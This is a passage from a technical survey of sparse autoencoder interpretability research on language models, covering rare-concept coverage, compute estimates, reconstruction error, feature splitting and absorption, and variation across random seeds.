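Suppose a dictionary with $N$ alive latents has one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept it covers then has frequency $f_1/N$, so the threshold falls in inverse proportion to $N$, as it did in the experiment. For the threshold to be just below $1/N$, the most common concept would have to appear on nearly every token. That is conceivable for something as general as "English prose", but nobody has checked.

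The frequencies are rough estimates. Templeton and colleagues searched a sample similar to the dictionary's training text for each name with a space on either side. This search counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma, as well as descriptions and names in other languages, which many latents respond to. Most concepts are therefore more frequent than the estimates, and the match with one over the number of alive latents may be partly luck. The comparison between dictionaries is more reliable because the same miscounting affects all three.

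It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's training text or in the model's. The dictionaries learned from text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the dictionary's text matters, researchers can choose text in which the concept they want is more common. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 12 million alive latents could have a latent for a concept that usually occurs once in a billion tokens, provided the dictionary learned from a collection where the concept is 100 times as common.

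*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes specialised autoencoders designed to capture rare concepts from a particular domain. In a forum discussion, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant reports training an autoencoder only on chess data and getting only latents about chess. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which rare concepts to look for, whereas a general dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody thought of.

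The link between rarity and missing latents also appears in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares these models' latents with concepts that people had marked in photographs. None of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed that colouring. The study attributes this to the data containing too few such birds for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated latent.

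### What a billion latents would take

If the frequency rule continues to hold, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents before a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has an even chance of getting its own latent. That is 83 times as many alive latents as the 34M dictionary has.

Compute grows faster than that. Templeton and colleagues reason that an autoencoder may need to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn a latent for it. The rarest concepts within reach of $N$ latents occur about once in $N$ tokens, so the amount of training text must grow in proportion to $N$. Since compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, it grows as $N^2$:

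$$\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 7{,}000.$$

Gao and colleagues measured a gentler trend on GPT-4, $n^{1.65}$, though they expect it to break down for very large dictionaries. The table shows both versions, relative to the 34M dictionary and assuming the share of dead latents stays the same.

| The concept occurs once in | Alive latents | Compute, if text grows in proportion | Compute, on the GPT-4 trend |
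|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 8 times as many | 70 times as much | 33 times as much |
| 1 billion tokens | 83 times | 7,000 times | 1,500 times |
| 10 billion tokens | 830 times | 700,000 times | 66,000 times |

The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times. Storage is also a problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary of a billion latents would consist of two matrices with 4.1 trillion entries each. Together they would be about 1,000 times the size of the language model, and they would cover only one of its 32 layers.

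Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in all layers of Claude 3 Sonnet by this method would take much more compute than training the model, and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. They hoped for mixture-of-experts designs and for autoencoders that learn rare features from less text, perhaps by also using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in an activation.

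Even these estimates may be too low, since they assume that an autoencoder with enough latents will use them for the rare concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose features they knew. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. The most common features were present in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

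All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. The features they recovered were almost all common ones. About 54% of the features were more common than one in 3,200, so TopK's 43% is not far below what the frequency rule would predict, but the other three fall far short of it.

Rarity cannot be the only reason for those three failures. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three still recovered almost none. One of the three, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The frequency rule comes from ReLU autoencoders on one language model, and other designs may need more latents than it predicts. Features that aren't single directions could also use up latents. *Understanding sparse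 autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* includes a simulation in which 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### Where the estimates of the total come from

The compute needed to train a complete dictionary depends on how many concepts there are to find. Templeton and colleagues gave no figure for this, but they thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and they doubted whether finding all the features was the right way to think about the problem.

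The closest thing to a published calculation is a short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah starts from the roughly 13 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, some of which correspond to neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggests that Claude has at least 100 times as many features, or about 1.3 billion.

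Olah mentions two other possible sources of rare features, people and memorised passages. Claude has learned who Olah is, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for Olah. Each passage that the model has memorised might also have features of its own. The note appears in a collection that Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary thoughts shared at a lab meeting.

The argument makes a large number plausible but doesn't support a specific one. It assumes that the ratio of coffee shops and streets to neighbourhoods holds for everything in the dictionary. But Templeton and colleagues also found latents for positions in a list, and it is hard to think of a hundred finer concepts behind "second item". More importantly, the argument assumes that what Claude knows has a direction in its activations. A model might answer a question about an intersection by combining features for the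 two streets, without having a feature for the intersection.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024), which announced the 16-million-latent dictionary, said that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take "billions or trillions of features", but gave no calculation. Under the frequency rule, and assuming that text grows in proportion to the number of latents, a trillion alive latents would take about 7 billion times the compute of the 34M dictionary.

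Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the figure of a billion widely known in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that "we believe" there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model", and elsewhere that models "likely contained billions of concepts", but gave no calculation or source for either statement. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is roughly the number of latents it trained. Only about 12 million of those were alive, so if the model does have a billion concepts, the dictionary had latents for at most 1.2% of them.

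Participants in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tried to calculate a number from the size of the model. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they assumed a model like Llama-70B, with 70 billion parameters and about 8,200 dimensions. Their three approaches gave very different answers:

- A dictionary might need about as many parameters as the model. Dividing 70 billion by the number of dimensions gives 8.5 million features.
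- Theory and experiments on memorisation suggest that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its dimensions, which gives 67 million.
- A model of this size might store about 6 billion bits of memorised information. At 12 bits per feature, that makes 500 million.

The largest of these is about 60 times the smallest. The person who proposed 500 million thought 12 bits per feature was probably optimistic, and didn't expect sparse autoencoders to work for features that rare anyway.

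Later work has used the figure of a billion without measuring it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and estimate that these features overlap about as much as a billion would in a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They add that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the unknown number of true features, citing Templeton and colleagues, who had no estimate of the total. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that larger dictionaries recover the most common features first, and calls the true number "unknown (and likely very large)". As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of this number for any large language model.

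Geometry doesn't narrow the range much. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions needed grows logarithmically with the number of features, if the number present at once stays the same. Going from 34 million features to a billion would then take only about 20% more dimensions. A model could therefore fit a billion features, though training may not put that many there.

### What counts as one concept

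The estimates are hard to compare partly because they count different things. A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could together identify if one represented large cities that aren't capitals and the other represented places in New York State. The missing London boroughs may be present in the same way, for instance through one latent for a part of London and another for a well-known local landmark.

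Twelve million latents can form about 72 trillion pairs, although most would never occur or would mean nothing. A model that can name every borough therefore doesn't need a separate direction for each one. The 60% result measures how many boroughs have their own latent, not how much the activations reveal about the rest. Someone who searches the dictionary's labels for a borough that exists only as a combination won't find it, and would need to know which latents to combine.

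The count also depends on how finely one divides concepts. London can be one concept, 32 boroughs, or many thousands of streets and shops, and a model may represent all of these levels at once. Counting every fact the model can recall gives a much larger total than counting only the parts it uses to build those facts.

Continuous quantities also make features hard to count. In the same collection as the note on rare features, Olah discusses features with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays. Each point on the circle corresponds to its own direction. Counting every direction as a feature would give infinitely many features, while counting the whole circle would give only one, even though a sparse autoencoder might use seven latents or several dozen for it.

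Coverage of a specified list is a clearer measure than coverage of all concepts, because a figure such as "about 1% of all concepts" depends on a denominator that nobody has defined. Another group could check and dispute a result such as "about 60% of the London boroughs".

### Rare concepts in ordinary text

Even if there were a billion concepts in total, the share with a latent would understate how much ordinary text a dictionary covers, because the missing concepts are mostly rare. Olah suggests that extremely rare features could be the vast majority and still matter less, since they seldom occur.

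Zipf's law makes it possible to estimate the difference. Suppose a model has exactly a billion concepts with frequencies proportional to $1/r$, and a dictionary has a latent for each of the 12 million most common. The share of all occurrences that it covers is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{12{,}000{,}000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} 1/r} \approx \frac{16.9}{21.3} \approx 79\%.$$

The dictionary would have latents for 1.2% of the concepts but cover 79% of their occurrences. With a trillion concepts it would still cover 60% of occurrences, so coverage doesn't depend very strongly on the total number of concepts.

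It depends far more on how quickly the frequencies fall. If they are proportional to $1/r^a$, Zipf's law is the case $a=1$, and small changes in $a$ make a large difference:

| Exponent $a$ | Share of occurrences covered by the commonest 12 million of a billion concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 79% |
| 1.2 | 98% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the right exponent for the concepts in a language model, and researchers assume very different values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 0.5 for their artificial features, while the simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* used 1.5. The frequency rule fits an exponent near 1, but only over the range the three Claude dictionaries cover, from about one token in a million to one in 12 million. The billion-concept case extends that pattern by nearly another factor of 100.

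Coverage of 79% would also leave gaps in almost every passage. If a passage involves 20 concepts and each independently has a 79% chance of having a latent, about four will lack one on average. Only about one such passage in 100 would have a latent for every concept.

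## What the reconstruction leaves out

When a concept has no latent of its own, either other latents approximate its direction or it ends up in the reconstruction error. The error also has other sources, which adding latents may not reduce. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate the sources by studying the error vector $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

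### Splitting the error

Engels and colleagues start from a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions captures. Under this hypothesis, the reconstruction error contains the features that the dictionary hasn't learned, some or all of the dense component, and mistakes about features it has learned, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

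Nobody can observe these parts separately in a language model, so Engels and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the error from the activation:

$$\mathbf{e} \approx B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}.$$

If the features missing from the dictionary lie along directions well separated from those in it, a matrix $B$ that keeps only the missing features' directions would turn the activation into exactly the missing part. A matrix should capture the encoder's mistakes poorly, because they depend on which latents pass their thresholds. When a linear regression predicts the reconstruction error from the activation, its prediction is the *linear error* and the remainder is the *nonlinear error*.

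The main result of "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" is that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). The regression used public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1 8B, with 150,000 activations for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. Depending on the dictionary, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a separate regression predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the vector's squared norm.

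The result for the norm is what one would expect if the error consisted largely of features missing from the dictionary. Suppose these features are perpendicular to each other and to those in the dictionary, and each is either absent from the text or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared norm of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2 $ over the missing features present in the text. This equals the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\sum_i s_i\mathbf{d}_i$, summed over all the missing features. Beyond the first few layers, simpler cues such as the token's identity or the activation's length predicted the error much less well.

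The regression seems to have detected more than the reconstructions being too short. Those for Gemma were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the regression had detected only this, the linear error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the score for the error vector is an average over its entries, which is not quite the share of its total variance, and that an error can be predictable without being interpretable.

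The regression alone cannot separate absent features from the dense component. For that, Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same L0:

| Part of the error | How they estimate it | As the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Unexplained variance above its fitted floor | Shrinks towards zero |
| Remaining linear error | Gap between the floor and the nonlinear error | Stays |
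| Nonlinear error | Variance still unexplained after adding the regression's prediction to the reconstruction | Roughly constant |

The last row holds for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers with the most publicly available dictionaries. In the other layers examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew.

Larger dictionaries also do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of the 9B model, multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. Splitting each token's error into a linear and a nonlinear part showed that the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same.

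One test of whether the split between linear and nonlinear error is meaningful was to train a new autoencoder on each part of the error from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer features the dictionary has not learned, but they are too small to show that it contains none. The method for splitting the error estimated the components well in artificial data built from an autoencoder's own latents, but failed on sums of random directions.

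Chess provides a more direct test for absent features, because researchers know which properties of the board to look for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that linear probes on a network trained on chess moves scored 0.98 at detecting these properties, while single latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.48. The activations encoded the properties linearly, but often no latent captured them.

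### The error floor

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance with a power law plus a constant, the same form that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fit as

$$U(n)=0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest dictionary in the collection has about a million latents.

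*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fits a similar law to dictionaries with 16,000 to 128,000 latents at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The study varied the number of distinct training activations separately from the length of training, so its formula has one term for too few latents and another for too little data. Under this formula, a dictionary with 32 latents active per token would explain 76% of the variance if both terms were zero. The best dictionary trained in the study explained 72%.

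These constants describe autoencoders trained in the usual way, at the sizes people have tried. Extrapolated, they imply that even an indefinitely large dictionary trained this way would miss about a fifth of the variance, although some dictionary of sufficient size could reconstruct anything. If this floor persists, a dictionary could have a latent for every concept a person could name and still leave that fifth unexplained, so the floor is a poor measure of how many concepts are missing.

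One possible cause is that activations lie on curved surfaces. A sum of a few directions covers a flat region, so it fits a curved surface well only near the point where the two touch. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Measures of curvature predicted how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew at each layer, including in blocks of layers left out of the fit. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate an error floor, and within each model, those with more curvature and more local degrees of freedom had higher floors.

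Degrees of freedom and curvature tend to rise together in language models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary each separately. The number of degrees of freedom mainly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature mainly determined the error at the largest size they trained, 4,096 latents. Autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature is thus a plausible cause of slow progress, but these results don't prove that the error has a floor, because more latents could approximate a curve ever more finely.

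### How much the error matters to the model

Engels and colleagues tested whether the language model uses the nonlinear error, the part of the activation that dictionaries never capture. They replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Adding back the nonlinear part reduced the model's next-token loss, so losing it does harm the model's predictions. For both parts, the reduction was roughly proportional to the size of the part added back, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear error.

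Earlier in 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 small had suggested that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities several times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This was worrying because it implied that autoencoders systematically lose the information that matters most for the model's predictions.

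Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attributed most of the effect to the use of random errors as the baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, including many that hardly affect the model. For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim took the direction of the difference between two other real activations, or between two random vectors with the same variances and correlations as real ones. Errors of equal size in these directions did roughly as much harm as the reconstruction errors. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, so part of the original effect may remain.

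Reconstruction errors may do about as much harm as other realistic errors of the same size, but size is an imperfect guide to importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

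The scale of each direction also influences which features an autoencoder neglects. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied autoencoders trained on a model's output scores. If the output layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error in the second. When they undid such scaling in artificial data, the average match between learned and true directions rose from 0.51 to 0.91. The benefit depended on how they generated the features, and in another setting the same correction made recovery worse.

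### Errors from the encoder

Even with the right dictionary, an autoencoder makes errors if its encoder picks the wrong latents or strengths. The example with three directions at 120 degrees showed this for one small dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that some error of this kind is unavoidable whenever there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together.

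Their proof extends the argument from that example to any number of features. To match the best sparse description, each row of the encoder would have to be perpendicular to every feature but its own. That requires as many dimensions as features, and in superposition there are fewer dimensions than features. The resulting difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse description is called the *amortisation gap*. The gap comes with a gain in speed, since the encoder computes its output in one pass instead of searching for the best combination of features for every activation.

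The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination, including ones that may never occur in text, and doesn't show how large the gap is on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three present at a time. When they supplied the correct dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer produced strengths that correlated nearly 10% better with the true ones, and a separate search for each activation did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the search and the extra layer both found directions about 10% more accurately than the ordinary autoencoder. A weak encoder can therefore cause errors in the learned directions as well as in the strengths.

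O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 small. The encoder with an extra layer had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary one (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36), but twice as many of its latents were dead. Automatically written labels also predicted its latents better, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6. These scores are evidence against the concern that stronger encoders produce uninterpretable latents, but they don't show whether the model itself can use what such encoders find, which Bricken and colleagues doubted. The ordinary encoder was also the older ReLU version with an L1 penalty, not TopK or JumpReLU.

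More powerful encoders can reduce reconstruction error without finding better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, encoders that choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error reconstructed well but recovered the true features poorly. These encoders used the overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

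The encoder seems to cause little of the reconstruction error in large modern dictionaries. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, which picks latents step by step for each activation. With the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%, and its nonlinear part hardly changed. The test doesn't show whether a better encoder during training would have produced a better dictionary.

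Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network were somewhat more useful. The residual stream is a running total of the outputs of earlier components, so dictionaries for those components contain information about what the layer-20 dictionary missed. Linear regressions on each component's reconstruction predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error.

### Specialised autoencoders for rare concepts

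Some of the reconstruction error comes from features that are absent from the training data, and this is the part that better data can address directly. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature appears on a share $p$ of tokens, a collection of $U$ independent activations lacks it with probability $(1-p)^U$. A collection of 320 million activations therefore has a 73% chance of missing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Training repeatedly on a collection that lacks the concept doesn't help.

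*Decoding Dark Matter* addresses this with specialised autoencoders, made by adapting a general dictionary to a domain. The physics experiment started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B and a sample of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. A retrieval model then searched a large collection of web text and found 13.9 million tokens of passages with a similar meaning to the sample. The dictionary was trained on these passages for another 1,000 steps.

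At equal sparsity, the specialised version of the dictionary did less damage to the language model's predictions than a version trained further on the whole web collection. This held for both physics papers and a separate set of physics instructions. The specialised version's latents also promoted a larger share of the rare tokens in physics text, many of them technical terms. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by matching words. Repeated training on the small starting sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the instructions, a sign of overfitting.

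A second experiment tested whether specialised latents are more useful for editing a model. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses from examples of only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Deleting latents that represent gender should force it to use other evidence. Specialised dictionaries, trained on 8 million tokens retrieved with five biographies, raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 12.5%. Choosing which latents to delete relied on labelled examples of all four combinations of gender and profession, which a practitioner might not have.

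Even within a domain, ordinary training favours the common concepts because it minimises the average loss. *Decoding Dark Matter* therefore also tests a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses $L_i$:

$$\tilde{L}=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right).$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, a $t$ near zero gives the ordinary average of 2, while $t=5$ gives 2.86, close to the larger loss. Dictionaries trained this way detected more rare concepts. Their latents allowed less precise control over individual concepts, so the method suits a search for rare warning signs better than fine-grained editing.

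## Why dictionaries of different sizes and seeds disagree

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better but doesn't necessarily cover more concepts, so the number of latents is a poor count of the concepts found. Some of the extra latents split concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, and others combine them. Even at a fixed size, retraining from a different random seed produces many latents that the first run didn't.

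### Feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues saw two kinds of growth in their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The 1M dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, which becomes two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. The new latents have directions close to the original's but respond to more specific things, a pattern called *feature splitting*. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of latents about earthquakes that has no counterpart in the 1M dictionary. If San Francisco counts as a single concept, only the earthquake latents increase the number of concepts covered.

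Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone looking for all the words that begin with that letter can find both latents and combine them. Splitting is worse when no general latent remains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even though the language model may use the general concept.

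### Feature absorption

Sometimes the general latent remains but has gaps. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that activates on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activates instead. This is called *feature absorption*, and it results from rewarding sparsity.

Suppose the model has a feature $\mathbf{d}_1$ for "starts with S" and a feature $\mathbf{d}_2$ for "short", which are perpendicular, have length one and always appear at strength 1. Every token with $\mathbf{d}_2$ also has $\mathbf{d}_1$. Two dictionaries can then reconstruct the activations perfectly:

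| Token | Activation | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | $\mathbf{d}_1$ | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |

In the dictionary with absorption, the "short" latent has the direction $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$, so it supplies the S information itself. Let $p_1$ be the share of tokens with only the broad feature, $p_{12}$ the share with both, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that reconstruction stays perfect at every $\delta$, while the average sum of the two strengths is

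$$p_1 + p_{12}(2-\delta).$$

More absorption always makes this sum smaller. In the artificial data, the broad feature was present in 25% of samples and the narrow one in 5%, so full absorption would lower the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the direction $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ keeps its length of 1.41. If training holds every direction at length one, the "short" latent needs a strength of 1.41 instead, which still adds less to the sum than two latents at strength 1.

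TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ active latents for something else. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder. They also saw a weaker version when the narrow feature appeared without the broad one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the broad latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1.

Researchers tested whether Gemma depends on the first-letter information absorbed by the "short" latent. They trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S" and prompted Gemma to name the first letter of each word. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened Gemma's preference for the correct letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

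Their *absorption rate* is the share of tokens, among those whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, on which none of the letter's main latents activate and a single other latent supplies the missing information. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents.

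This measure probably misses some absorption, because it excludes cases that several narrow latents absorb together and cases where the broad latent activates weakly. But spelling is an extreme case. The word "short" always starts with S, while most categories have looser boundaries, so absorption may be less common elsewhere. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent. Someone using one latent to detect deception, for example, could miss the cases that a narrower latent has absorbed.

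### Stitching and decomposing dictionaries

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's own set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The researchers tested completeness by *stitching*, or inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, but if the error rises, the combined dictionary is probably adding the same information twice. They then replaced the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the new ones.

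Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, they called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 resembled latents in the smaller dictionary. Since the larger dictionary had 768 more latents, most of the growth brought in new information, at least at this very small size.

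Some of those 879 latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, so they seemed to be combinations. Training for sparsity also favours such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can describe the same objects with only one active at a time.

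To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of another dictionary's latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent's label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

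Despite these results, GPT-2 could still have a separate feature for Einstein. Almost every text that mentions him presents him as a scientist, so absorption could add the "scientist" direction to an Einstein latent even if he had his own direction in the model. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. Leask and colleagues studied two small models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed set of features could produce the same disagreements. In dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, they found that about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes they tested.

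Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A dictionary with one latent for San Francisco may be better for detecting mentions of the city, while one with eleven may be better for telling its parts apart.

### Different random seeds

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

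Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers had to work out which ones corresponded. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Letting each latent match its nearest neighbour gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one rule did not cause the low overlap.

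Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight, or roughly 103,000 latents across all nine. If each represented a separate concept, retraining a dictionary would keep revealing thousands of new concepts, which seems unlikely.

Some of these unmatched latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its similarity to the closest latent under the other seed was only 0.10. On average, though, latents that appeared under more seeds were easier to interpret.

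How much dictionaries disagree depends on how they are trained. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. In earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2, over 90% of latents reappeared under another seed. The low overlap for TopK therefore can't directly measure how many features a model has. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

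*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. The study estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

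Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents often reflect structure that different runs share. For example, part of the activation might vary within a plane. One run might describe the plane with latents pointing north and east, and another with latents pointing north-east and south-east. Both runs have found the same plane, but no latent in one closely matches a latent in the other, because even the nearest pairs are 45 degrees apart. Experiments on artificial data with known features confirmed that autoencoders can recover such a shared subspace without agreeing on the individual latents. Counting the unmatched latents from every run as separate discoveries would then count the same structure several times.

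### The wrong number of active latents

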